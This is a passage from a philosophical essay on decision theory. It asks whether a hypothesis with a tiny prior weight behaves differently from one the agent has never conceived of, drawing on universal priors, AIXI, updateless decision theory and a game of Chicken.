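- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

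An agent that maximises expected value is timid if it has an upper limit on value and reckless if it has none. The second premise therefore works best for a timid agent.

One problem with timidity is that the agent's choices can depend on things it cannot affect. If the value of good lives has an upper limit, helping people on Earth may be worth almost nothing because a great many people have lived well in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, and it is hard to see why those distant lives should make people in extreme poverty matter less.

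A limit on value can also make unlikely hypotheses more important. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was horrible and someone falsified the records. One option would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate, and the other would benefit a few people if the theory is true. If the records are accurate, the world is already so close to the upper limit that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. Suppose it adds 10^−12, while benefiting the few would add 10^−6 if the theory were true. The second option is then better as long as the theory has a probability of more than about one in a million.

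This is consistent with the limit of wR on a hypothesis's influence, because whether the hypothesis changes the choice depends on how that influence compares with the lead, and here the utility function has made the lead tiny. An agent with bounded utility can safely ignore a weight of 2^−100 in most ordinary choices, but not when the options are almost equally good under every likely hypothesis.

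Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble from any reckless theory, with a 1/2 chance of one payoff, a 1/4 chance of a much better one, a 1/8 chance of a better one still, and so on. Two plausible principles imply that the gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes. You would then pay to exchange your winnings for another try, however large they were. They also argue that a reckless agent would prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite payoff.

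### Treating small probabilities as zero

An agent could ignore small probabilities instead of limiting utility. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero "regardless of the utilities associated with those possibilities". An agent who followed this rule would deliberately choose as if it were unaware of very improbable hypotheses.

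Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes two versions of rounding down, one for low objective chances and one for low subjective probabilities. Only the second is relevant here, because the weights in a universal prior are subjective probabilities.

The rule would exclude far too much if it were applied to single programs. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, or roughly 2^−51. An agent that ignored every program with a smaller weight would ignore almost any theory that takes more than six characters of text to encode. It would have to apply the threshold to something broader, such as the total probability of each outcome, but the result would then depend on what counts as one outcome.

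Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some large number N. The game is clearly worth playing, since at worst you lose a dollar and on average you win (N − 1)/2 dollars. But if N is large enough, every outcome has a probability below the threshold, and ignoring them all leaves nothing to evaluate. Grouping outcomes of equal value doesn't help because each one has a different value. The agent could instead discount outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. But Pruss points out that this rule doesn't determine which outcomes to discount first, and the game will look better if the agent starts with the smallest payoffs than with the largest.

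Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, ignores a small fixed share of the probability at each end, and uses the ignored outcomes only to break ties. In Pruss's game, it would disregard only the lowest and highest payoffs. Tail discounting also avoids the problem that one mixture can correspond to several lists of hypotheses, because it depends on the probabilities of outcomes, not on which programs contribute to them.

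But any fixed threshold produces strange results near it. Under tail discounting, a chance of creating 10^80 good lives can be no better than a chance of creating one, if the first probability is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold and the second is just above it. The agent will also still give up any sure payoff for a large enough payoff whose probability is slightly above the threshold. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences.

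Discounting can also go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million, and each car journey without a seat belt adds a one in ten million risk of death. If the agent considers each journey separately, it never wears a seat belt. Over 50,000 journeys, the added risk is about one in 200. Defenders of discounting can reply that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. This works for the car journeys, but not for every series of choices.

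Suppose an agent has a threshold of 2 per cent, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. It has a ticket that pays $1 with a 98 per cent chance and otherwise pays nothing. For half a cent, it can swap this for a ticket that also pays $1 with a 98 per cent chance, but otherwise leads to a fair coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. The loss has an overall chance of 1 per cent, so the agent ignores it. The new ticket then looks about a cent better, and the agent swaps. But if the ticket leads to the coin toss, the chance of the loss rises to 50 per cent, and the agent pays another half cent to avoid the toss. Whatever happens, it ends up with less money than if it had kept the first ticket.

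An updateless agent that used the same threshold to choose a whole plan at the start would avoid paying the second half cent, but only by going through with the coin toss and taking a 50 per cent risk of losing a million dollars.

### The exact condition

Without any special rule for small probabilities, we can state exactly when a tiny weight and no weight lead to the same choice. Suppose that the expected utilities converge and that option A is strictly the best when we leave out hypothesis h. For each alternative B, let D be A's lead over B from the remaining hypotheses, and let d be the amount by which B would be better than A if h were true. Adding h with weight w(h) changes A's lead from D to D − w(h) · d. So A remains strictly the best option if and only if, for every alternative B,

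w(h) · d < D.

If A does at least as well as B under h, d is negative or zero and the condition always holds. Otherwise, since w(h) is 2^−K(h), it holds when d/D is less than 2^K(h). For a 100-bit hypothesis, A remains the clear choice unless B's advantage under h is at least about 10^30 times A's lead under the other hypotheses.

The condition depends on how much the payoffs under h differ between the options, not on how large they are. If every option yields 10^(10^10) units of utility under h, then d is zero and the agent can ignore h.

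## How evidence separates a tiny weight from no weight

A hypothesis too improbable to affect an agent's choices today may affect them next year. A single capture raised Clara's probability for the en passant rule from one in a thousand to near certainty, while Ben's stayed at zero and Ana had none to revise. How much this difference matters in practice depends on how much evidence a tiny weight needs to grow and whether the agent ever receives it.

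### A debt of K bits

An observation favours h over a rival by one bit if it is twice as probable under h as under the rival, and by ten bits if it is about a thousand times as probable. Each bit doubles the odds on h against the rival. A hypothesis with a weight of 2^−K(h) therefore needs K(h) bits of evidence in its favour before it becomes a serious contender.

Recall that the mixture M can never fall below the prediction of h multiplied by its weight. For any observations x,

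M(x) ≥ 2^−K(h) · h(x).

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) calls this inequality "dominance" and describes it as the most important property of such a mixture. The inequality limits how often a tiny weight can cause the agent to make errors.

Suppose the observations are bits, and a true hypothesis h predicts every one of them with certainty. Then h(x) is always 1, so M(x) can never fall below 2^−K(h). For each bit, the agent guesses whichever value M makes more probable. When a guess is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so M(x) falls by at least half. Since M(x) starts at no more than 1, the agent can guess wrong at most K(h) times. If K(h) is 1,000, the agent guesses wrong at most 1,000 times in an infinite sequence, even though h started with a weight of 1 in 10^301.

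Solomonoff proved a similar bound for hypotheses that give only probabilities. It limits the expected sum, over the whole sequence, of the squared differences between M's probability for the next bit and the true probability. If h is true, Hutter puts this sum at no more than ½ · ln 2 · K(h), or about 0.35 × K(h), plus a constant, which is about 350 plus the constant for a 1,000-bit hypothesis. Each error of more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the agent should expect at most about 35,000 errors of that size, leaving out the constant. That is still many errors, but a bound that grew with 2^K instead of K would allow more than 10^300.

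No other prior would do much better than the universal prior. Hutter notes that for most environments, any predictor must make a number of errors roughly proportional to K.

The bound limits how many errors the agent makes, but not when it makes them. The hypotheses "all zeros" and "a trillion zeros, then ones" predict the same first trillion observations, so those observations leave the ratio of their weights unchanged. If the second hypothesis is true but started with a much smaller weight, the agent will be confidently wrong about the next observation. That one mistake may not matter in a guessing game, but it is serious if the first 1 means that a bridge has collapsed.

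### Drawing level after 500 observations

Suppose h takes 1,000 more bits to encode than its rival. Each observation is one of four symbols. Under the rival, all four are equally likely every time, while h predicts each observation with certainty. Each correct prediction gains h two bits on its rival, because the observed symbol was four times as probable under h.

| Observations | Odds on h against its rival |
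|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10^301 |
| 250 | 1 to 3 × 10^150 |
| 490 | 1 to a million |
| 500 | even |
| 510 | a million to 1 |

For most of this time, the agent behaves as if it had never conceived of h. Then, within 20 observations, the probability of h rises from one in a million to near certainty. A false hypothesis is very unlikely to do this by luck, since the chance of matching 500 random symbols is 1 in 4^500, or about 1 in 10^301.

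We can use the condition from the previous section to find when h starts to affect a choice. Suppose option A is better if the rival is true, and option B is better if h is true. The agent chooses A as long as the odds against h are greater than B's advantage under h divided by A's advantage under the rival. If B's advantage is a million times A's, the agent switches to B at around the 490th observation, while it still thinks h is almost certainly false.

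Evidence is usually weaker than two bits per observation. If h is the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the rival is that the coin is fair, each toss favours h by only about 0.03 bits on average when h is true. Accumulating 1,000 bits in favour of h then takes about 34,000 tosses.

### What a description is worth

Some evidence is far stronger. In *strong evidence is common*, Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The odds that a stranger's name is Mark Xu are at most about one to a million. Once he says it, the listener would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that the same name is on his driving licence. His words have therefore multiplied the odds by 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence.

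The same can happen with a hypothesis whose encoding is very long. Suppose a speaker is honest and well informed with probability c, and then describes the true hypothesis. Otherwise they make one up, choosing h with probability equal to its prior weight w. The chance of hearing an honest description of h is c · w, and the chance of hearing an invented one is (1 − c) · w. The w cancels, so an agent that hears h described should give it a probability of about c. With c at 1/2, a single description can raise the probability of h from 2^−1000 to about 1/2.

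This calculation depends on how speakers choose their falsehoods. If dishonest speakers choose h with a probability a thousand times its weight, and c is small, the resulting probability of h is only about c/1,000. The stranger in Pascal's mugging is an example, since a swindler has good reason to invent enormous rewards. Hearing the same speaker repeat the description also adds little, because someone who made it up would probably repeat it too. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, makes the related point that evidence this strong depends on mostly honest sources and tiny priors.

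Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Arrogance* that singling out a hypothesis takes roughly as many bits of evidence as the hypothesis has bits of complexity. With 100 million candidates, you need about 27 bits to give the right one a probability above 1/2. A test that wrongly passes one candidate in a million provides only 20 bits and leaves about a hundred candidates. He concludes that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence for general relativity when he wrote down the right equations, before anyone tested them during an eclipse.

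His *Privileging the Hypothesis* makes the same point with a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Narrowing them down to ten takes 27 bits of evidence, and another four are enough to pick the right box with better than even odds. If a competent investigator has reduced the possibilities to ten before you hear about them, most of the evidence needed to find the diamond has already been gathered.

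But commenters on *Einstein's Arrogance* object that people can also reach a theory by luck. You can specify a 1,000-bit theory by tossing a coin a thousand times, without having any evidence for it. Most theorists who believe they have found the right theory are wrong, so the fact that Einstein was right doesn't show that he had good grounds for confidence. The objection is correct, and it corresponds to a value of c near zero. A proposed hypothesis deserves far more than its prior weight only if the way someone arrived at it had something to do with whether it is true.

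### From X or Y to Z

An agent with the full universal prior can treat hearing a description of a hypothesis like any other observation. If the agent had never conceived of the hypothesis, the description would also add a new possibility, and ordinary updating has no rule for that.

Suppose a doctor is certain that a patient has disease X or disease Y, and thinks they are equally likely. A blood test gives a result that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under X and 1 in 2,000 under Y. She now thinks X is twice as likely as Y. Two more independent tests give the same result, and the odds rise to 8 to 1 in favour of X. A second doctor began with the same opinions, except that he gave a probability of one in a million to disease Z, under which the result is certain. After the same three results, he is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the patient has Z.

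The first doctor may suspect that she has missed something, since the results were so improbable under both diseases. But conditioning can't lead her to consider Z. It only redistributes probability among the possibilities in her prior, so if "X or Y" starts with a probability of 1, it stays at 1. She could set aside some probability for "something else", but she wouldn't know how probable "something else" makes the test result, so she couldn't tell how much the result supports it. To consider Z, she needs a new prior, as Ana does.

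Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* contrasts learning evidence with acquiring a new concept. Suppose you think the probability that your friend Jan is a liberal is 3/12, a centrist 2/12 and a conservative 7/12. If you learn that she isn't a conservative, conditioning gives you 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. If you instead learn nothing about Jan but acquire the concept of a leftist, conditioning doesn't determine what probability to give to "Jan is a leftist", or what to do with the other three probabilities.

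The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø introduced. It requires you to keep the odds among the old hypotheses the same when your awareness grows without new evidence. If you give "leftist" a probability of 1/4, the other three share the remaining 3/4 in their old proportions, which makes them 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16. The rule doesn't determine whether "leftist" should get 1/4 or 1/100.

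The universal prior fills this gap, at least for single programs, by giving a new program a weight of 2^−K and leaving the odds between the old programs unchanged. But this need not hold for statements, and the first premise of the argument for de facto unawareness has the same limitation.

In an example by Anna Mahtani that Pettigrew discusses, you are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You assign probability 1/2 to the singer being Bob and 1/2 to it being the landlord, so "the singer is a tenant" also has probability 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you keep the old odds, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" must still be equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The odds have to change because, if the other tenant is singing, "the singer is a tenant" is true and "the singer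 is Bob" is false.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, also reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, and accept that becoming aware of something can have "radical and unpredictable effects" on an agent's beliefs. In one of their examples, a conservationist is considering whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus, and has thought only about whether the moth will eat it. If she then realises that the moth might eat native plants instead, she could reasonably lower her confidence that it will eat the cactus relative to her confidence that it won't, even though she had already considered both possibilities.

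Pettigrew gives another counterexample. You have no reason to favour any of three possibilities, that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, so you give each a probability of 1/3. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might now divide your probability equally between the four positions, which makes "liberal" twice as probable as "conservative". This changes the old odds, but it is what you would have done if you had known about all four positions from the start.

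Pettigrew then applies six arguments for conditioning to awareness growth. All six support the same rule when an agent learns new evidence, but they support three different norms when its awareness grows. One norm leaves the new probabilities unconstrained, another constrains them modestly, and the third is implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence.

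A tiny weight also differs from unawareness in how far the prior determines later beliefs. The second doctor's prior already determined what he should believe after any series of test results, including those that led him to Z. The first doctor's prior gives her little guidance on what to believe once someone mentions Z.

An agent committed to the universal prior can avoid most of this difficulty by giving Z its usual weight and then updating on everything it has ever observed. It is then worse off only for the period before it thought of Z. But it must have kept the observations themselves. If the first doctor remembers only that the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of X, she can't work out how well Z explains the test results.

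### A prior that keeps the agent from looking

A tiny weight can grow only if the agent sees evidence for the hypothesis, and an agent's actions partly determine what it sees. Leike and Hutter (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015) show that a universal prior can keep AIXI, the theoretical agent from the previous section, from ever looking for that evidence. They call such a prior dogmatic.

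AIXI chooses actions and receives observations and rewards. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that give probabilities for observations and rewards depending on what the agent does. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has two levers. The left one pays 0.02 on average and the right one would pay 1. One can construct the dogmatic prior as follows:

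1. Choose any policy that a program can carry out, such as always pulling the left lever, and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
2. Define an environment N that behaves exactly like the mixture M as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, N gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Form a new mixture, M′ = ½ · N + (ε/2) · M. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so M′ counts as universal. With ε at 0.01, M's share is 0.005, which makes the odds 100 to 1 in favour of N.
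4. Let AIXI choose its actions using M′.

As long as the agent pulls the left lever, N and M give every observation the same probability, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. The right lever has an expected reward of 0 under N and at most 1 under M. Weighted by those odds, the average is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. The left lever gives a reward of 0.02, so the agent never pulls the right one.

The same reasoning works for any computable policy, as long as the agent expects the policy to earn more than ε. If the agent's expected reward falls low enough, it has little to lose by trying something else and may do so.

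Odds of 100 to 1 against a hypothesis put it less than seven bits behind. In the earlier example, h made up a deficit of 1,000 bits in 500 observations, but the possibility that the right lever is safe never makes up this much smaller one, however long the agent waits. The weight is useless here because there is no relevant evidence, and that can make a larger weight useless as easily as a tiny one.

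This doesn't contradict the error bound because, as Leike and Hutter point out, AIXI still learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly. It can predict everything that happens to it and still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. It then acts as if it had never considered that the right lever might be safe, so an agent that updates can also be de facto unaware.

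In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this, because the prospect of losing all later rewards doesn't deter it.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to agents whose hypotheses don't include the mixture. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy, then punishes it, and the prior gives most of the weight to the twins. According to Leike and Hutter, any Bayesian agent that learns by acting is vulnerable if its prior can be reweighted freely, unless it looks far enough ahead and can always recover from its mistakes in the class of environments it considers.

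N is an elaborate environment, and its large weight comes from a reference machine designed to give it a short encoding, so one could object that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machine is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that each machine be able to simulate the other with a short program might not exclude the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, it needs only seven extra bits to simulate the original. For the original to simulate the dogmatic machine, the extra program has to describe little more than the original machine, the policy and ε, all of which may be simple.

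An agent could also explore more than is optimal under its prior. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an algorithm by Lattimore that explores enough to approach the best possible value on average over time, whichever reference machine it uses. But it must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If its hypothesis about the levers were true, a single experiment would end all its future rewards.

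### Too many programs to try

Everything so far assumes that the agent can calculate with all of its hypotheses, but a real agent has to find them first. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, strings of 100 bits. At 10^18 strings a second, going through them all would take about 40,000 years, and going through all strings of 110 bits would take about 40 million years. Even these estimates are too low, because they leave out the time needed to run each string as a program, and some programs never produce a prediction.

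Such an agent might consider only programs of up to, say, 60 bits, which effectively gives every longer program zero weight. In the example with four symbols, h could then make 5,000 correct predictions in a row without gaining any weight. The agent would keep treating the symbols as random, or switch to whichever short program predicted them best.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Hutter proved in 2003 that if a program can calculate a prior's predictions to any desired accuracy, then the prior can't dominate every computable hypothesis. Given any such predictor of bits, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing the bit to which it gives the lower probability. The predictor gives each bit in this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^−n. A hypothesis that predicts the sequence with certainty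 gives them a probability of 1, so the predictor falls at least one more bit behind it with every observation.

The sequence's shortest encoding is at most slightly longer than the predictor's own program. So for every agent that can calculate its predictions, there is a pattern, not much more complex than the agent itself, that it will never learn to predict.

If the agent kept raising its cutoff, it would eventually reach every program and could test each new one against its stored observations. But a search by length reaches a 1,000-bit program only after about 10^301 others. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could take the possibility into account in its decision without more evidence or reflection. By that standard, an agent that would find h after another 10^290 years of searching is unaware of it now, even if its definition of the prior gives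 h a positive weight.

Testing a program is usually far easier than finding it. An agent that is told a 1,000-bit hypothesis can check it against its records without trying the other 10^301 programs, and the description may also be good evidence. Such an agent can therefore use other people's hypotheses as a practical way to learn of possibilities it would never have reached alone.

### Unawareness as unfinished computation

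In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, West (2026) suggests treating all unawareness in this way. He is replying to DiGiovanni (2026), who argues in *Cluelessness* that our unawareness of many possible consequences undermines our grounds for choosing between actions. West thinks we often have the relevant facts already but haven't finished working out what they imply.

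He starts with an agent's current estimate, v, of how much better one action is than another. Further thought may change the estimate, but a rational agent shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. Let R be the agent's expected value for the square of the total change still to come. Then the probability that unlimited reflection would reverse the ranking is at most

R / (R + v²).

If v is three times the square root of R, for example, the probability is at most 10 per cent. West proposes that the agent keep thinking until this limit is low enough. He compares this with the chess engine Stockfish, which searches for longer if its preferred move keeps changing. He also argues that people tend to think first of the considerations they consider most important, so R should shrink fairly quickly.

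This is a good description of an agent that hasn't yet reached the longer programs. The definition of the universal prior already determines their weights, but the agent hasn't had time to calculate with them. The inequality is also correct, given its assumptions, but R is hard to know. As we saw with the total weight of long hypotheses, no agent can calculate a length beyond which all remaining hypotheses together weigh less than a given tolerance. An agent can estimate R from how much its opinion has changed so far, but that is a forecast about hypotheses it hasn't reached, and it can't verify the forecast without reaching them.

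A search that starts with the shortest programs examines the largest prior weights first, but once evidence arrives, the most important hypothesis may be a long program. In the example with four symbols, after 510 observations the agent should be almost certain of a program 1,000 bits longer than its rival. If it has tried only short programs, its estimates may have been stable for a long time. West accepts that his limit on the probability of a reversal need not be small and that an agent's information may be poor, so he isn't claiming that a stable estimate is correct.

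Chess also makes his case look easier than it is, because an engine has all the rules programmed in. Suppose its programmers forgot to include en passant. The engine could search for another hour without changing its evaluation of a pawn advance, because the capture isn't on its list of legal moves. Like Ana, it can't deduce the missing rule from the rules it has. It could find the rule by computation only if it searched through possible sets of rules, which are also programs, so the number to try has the same exponential growth.

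## Why an updateless agent can ignore what it later learns

For an agent that updates, evidence can raise a weight of one in 10^301 to near certainty. According to the third premise of the argument for de facto unawareness, this growth doesn't help an updateless agent, because it judges its policy by the initial weights whatever it later observes. The premise is true by definition, but an updateless agent often does exactly what an updating agent would do, however small the weights are. The two can differ when a single choice affects several branches at once, because the updateless agent can then be certain that a hypothesis is true and still act as if it were false.

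### The value of a policy

The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. If we group the outcomes in the earlier formula by hypothesis, the value of a policy σ is

U(σ) = Σ w(h) · V(h, σ), summed over all hypotheses h.

Here w(h) is the initial weight of h, and V(h, σ) is the expected utility of following σ if h is true.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes an agent that first calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, which it can do before receiving any input, and remembers the best one. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the corresponding output in that mapping without having to calculate expected utility again.

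The policy is like a table that lists an action for each possible observation. Whether the agent behaves as though it had learned something depends on the action listed for its observation.

### Choices that matter in only one branch

Suppose that what the agent would do after observing x affects its payoff only if x actually occurs. It can then fill in the line for x without looking at the rest of the table. An action a on that line adds

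Σ w(h) · h(x) · u(h, x, a)

to the value of the policy, where h(x) is the probability of x under h, and u(h, x, a) is the utility of doing a after x if h is true. The best action is the one with the highest sum.

An updating agent would divide each w(h) · h(x) by their total, M(x), so that its probabilities add up to 1. This divides the sum for every action by the same positive number, so the same action still has the highest sum. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, notes this in *Why and why not Bayesian updating*. An agent that skipped the division would make the same choices, even though its beliefs would only get weaker as it saw more.

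His *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced the theory, gives the example of an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it gets a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Before the first draw, it can work out that the best policy is always to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. The agent would appear to an onlooker to be learning from the draws.

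The same thing happens with very small weights. In the example with four symbols, h took 1,000 more bits to encode than its rival and predicted every symbol with certainty. If the rival has weight w, then h has weight w × 2^−1000. One line of the table covers the case where the first 510 symbols are exactly the ones h predicts. The rival gives this case a probability of 4^−510, or 2^−1020, so on this line the updateless agent counts h with a weight of w × 2^−1000 and the rival with a weight of w × 2^−1020. Both weights are tiny, but the first is about a million times the second. An updating agent reaches the same odds after 510 observations, so the two agents switch from one option to the other at the same point.

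So a tiny absolute weight is harmless here. Every hypothesis detailed enough to describe our world has one, because it has to specify the laws of nature, any arbitrary constants and the observer's location in the world. If that takes 10,000 bits, the hypothesis has a weight of about 5 in 10^3011. An updateless agent that ignored hypotheses with weights this small would ignore every serious account of its own surroundings.

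A commenter under *Why and why not Bayesian updating* points out that weights that only shrink soon become too small for a computer to represent. The usual 64-bit number format rounds 2^−1100 to exactly zero. A program that stored weights this way would give a 1,100-bit hypothesis a weight of zero, which no evidence could then raise, as with the en passant rule for Ben. Storing the logarithms of the weights avoids this.

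Skipping the division can also be useful. Another commenter says that search teams spread points over a map according to where a missing person might be, and remove points as they search areas without success. If the map started with 10,000 points and only 1,000 are left, the person may well be off the map. Scaling the points back up to 10,000 after each search would hide this warning. A similar warning could have helped the first doctor, who had considered only diseases X and Y.

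### What coupling adds

*Towards a New Decision Theory* also explains which branches an agent can ignore when making a choice. Dai treats each hypothesis as a program that may run the agent's own decision procedure at some point. When the agent receives an input X, it looks for programs that run its procedure on X or whose results depend logically on what the procedure would output. It can ignore the rest without setting their probabilities to zero.

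In the counterfactual mugging, a single output affects both branches, so the agent can't ignore the branch in which it won, even though it knows it lost.

Dai also reports Paolo Ghirardato's theorem that an agent satisfies a set of seven axioms exactly when it maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. The mugging violates the axiom Ghirardato calls consequentialism, which requires, roughly, that once you have learned A, your preferences don't depend on what your options would have led to if A had been false.

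We can work out from the sum over hypotheses how much difference coupling makes. Take a hypothesis h with a tiny weight and a rival g with a much larger one. After observing x, action a is better than action b by an amount d if h is true, and worse by an amount l if g is true. Suppose also that, under g, planning to do a after x has a cost c because of how others respond to the plan, whether or not x ever occurs. Comparing two policies that differ only on the line for x, the agent should plan to do a if

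w(h) · h(x) · d > w(g) · (g(x) · l + c).

Without coupling, c is zero. As evidence for h accumulates, g(x) shrinks relative to h(x) until the left side is larger. With coupling, the left side may never become larger, because no observation can reduce c, which isn't multiplied by g(x).

The mugging fits this condition. Let h be tails, g be heads, and a be refusing to pay. Refusing saves $100 if the coin landed tails, so d is 100, and costs $10,000 if it landed heads, so c is 10,000. Refusing is then better only if tails is more than 100 times as probable as heads, which gives the earlier threshold of 1/101.

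### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare. In the version Macé and colleagues use, one driver, Alice, sees her opponent's move before making her own. A normal opponent predicts Alice's policy perfectly and chooses his best response to it. A "crazy" opponent dares whatever her policy is. Alice dares if he swerves, so her possible policies differ only in what she does if he dares. Her prior probability that he is crazy is p.

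| If the opponent dares, Alice will… | Result against a normal opponent | Result against a crazy opponent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| dare | 0 (he swerves) | −10 (they crash) | −10p |
| give way | −1 (he dares) | −1 (he dares) | −1 |

An updating Alice always gives way to an opponent who dares, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. A normal opponent foresees this and dares, so Alice loses 1 every time. An updateless Alice compares the expected payoff of planning to dare, −10p, with the −1 she gets from planning to give way, and plans to dare if p is below 1/10. The condition with c gives the same answer. Giving way is better by 9 against a crazy opponent and worse by 1 against a normal one, so it is the better plan only if the crazy opponent has more than 1/9 of the normal opponent's weight.

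Macé and colleagues leave open how Alice should set p, but mention giving more weight to simpler hypotheses as a possible starting point. Suppose she uses a universal prior and the crazy opponent takes 20 bits more to describe than the normal one. The crazy opponent then has 2^−20 of the normal opponent's weight, so p is about one in a million. The policy of daring has an expected loss of about 0.00001, so she adopts it.

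Now the opponent dares. A normal opponent would have swerved, so Alice is certain that this one is crazy and that daring means a crash. She dares anyway and loses 10. For an updating agent, a deficit of 20 bits is trivial, and here a single observation more than makes up for it. But the observation doesn't change the fact that she would lose 1 if a normal opponent expected her to give way.

An Alice who had never conceived of a crazy opponent would also plan to dare, and if she kept to her plan after seeing her opponent dare, she would crash too. The first Alice had the hypothesis in her prior and the second did not, but they acted the same way. Only 20 bits were enough to make the first Alice de facto unaware of the hypothesis.

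Alice has not made a mistake by the standards of her prior. She expected about a million normal opponents for every crazy one, and giving way would have left her worse off by 1 against each normal opponent. Her policy led to the crash, but she expected it to work almost every time. The policy looks foolish only if crazy opponents are much more common than her prior implies.

Opponents who dare regardless may well be more common than the 20-bit hypothesis alone implies. Macé and colleagues count an opponent as crazy if he dares by mistake, or because he wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. If normal opponents make such a mistake one time in 50, then p, the total probability that the opponent will dare regardless, is at least 0.02, and the 20-bit hypothesis adds almost nothing to it. Alice still plans to dare at that rate, but she would plan to give way if opponents made mistakes more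 than one time in ten. Her plan depends on p rather than on the weight of any one program.

### Evidence that a normal opponent could fake

Alice's certainty is useless because a normal opponent could have dared too, and would have if that made her give way. Other evidence is harder to fake. Suppose every crazy opponent has a medical report that no normal opponent can obtain, and Alice sees before the game whether her opponent has one. She can plan to give way only to an opponent with the report. A normal opponent gains nothing from this plan, so he still swerves. She loses 1 instead of 10 against a crazy opponent, so she should adopt the plan however small p is.

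If a normal opponent can forge the report with probability q, he will try. When the forgery succeeds, he dares and Alice loses 1, so c, her expected loss against a normal opponent, is now q. Her gain against a crazy opponent is still 9, so she should trust the report only if q is less than nine times the ratio of the crazy opponent's prior weight to the normal opponent's. If the crazy opponent takes 20 more bits to describe, q must be below about 1 in 117,000.

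The K-bit requirement from the previous section therefore reappears in another form. An updating agent considers how much more probable the evidence is under h than under the rival. For an updateless agent in a coupled game, the evidence must also be hard for the rival to fake, with a forgery rate about as small as the prior weight of h. A forgery rate of 1 in 117,000 corresponds to nearly 17 bits. A dare provides no bits in this sense, because any opponent can issue one at will.

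Alice can also learn from games with other people. Suppose she will play a hundred different opponents in turn, and each cares only about his own game. She considers two hypotheses. One is that nobody is crazy, and the other, which takes 20 more bits to specify, is that one opponent in five is. She plans to dare until she meets an opponent who dares, and from then on to give way to anyone who dares.

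If nobody is crazy, each opponent foresees that Alice would dare in his game, so he swerves and she loses nothing by following the new plan. If one in five is crazy, she crashes once and then loses 1 in each later game, whereas she would lose an average of 2 per game by always daring. The new plan is better under the second hypothesis and no worse under the first, so she should prefer it if she gives the second any positive weight. If she had never thought of crazy opponents, she would have had no reason to make the plan.

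But if the same normal opponent played all hundred games, he could dare in the first, accept one crash, and have Alice give way in the other 99. Her plan would then do very badly under the hypothesis with the larger weight, so she would go back to daring every time.

### Leaving it to chance

Alice could also decide at random how to answer a dare, using a device whose outcome the opponent can't predict. Suppose a normal opponent, like Alice, loses 1 by giving way and 10 in a crash. If she plans to give way to a dare with a probability of 89 per cent, his expected loss from daring is 1.1, so he still gives way. Against a crazy opponent, her expected loss falls from 10 to 1.99.

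This plan leaves her no worse off against a normal opponent, so again any positive weight on the crazy one is enough to make it the better choice. If such a device is available, a tiny weight therefore leads Alice to behave quite differently from an unaware Alice, even though she learns the opponent's type only from his dare.

The result depends on Alice knowing exactly how much a normal opponent dislikes crashing. Suppose one normal opponent in a thousand loses only 5 in a crash, and so will dare if Alice gives way more than 80 per cent of the time. This type is still about a thousand times as probable as the crazy opponent, so she should lower her chance of giving way to just under 80 per cent to deter him. If she also considers opponents who lose only slightly more by crashing than by swerving, she may have to lower it almost to zero. The crazy opponent then hardly affects her policy,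 because the likelier opponents determine it.

### Fairness norms

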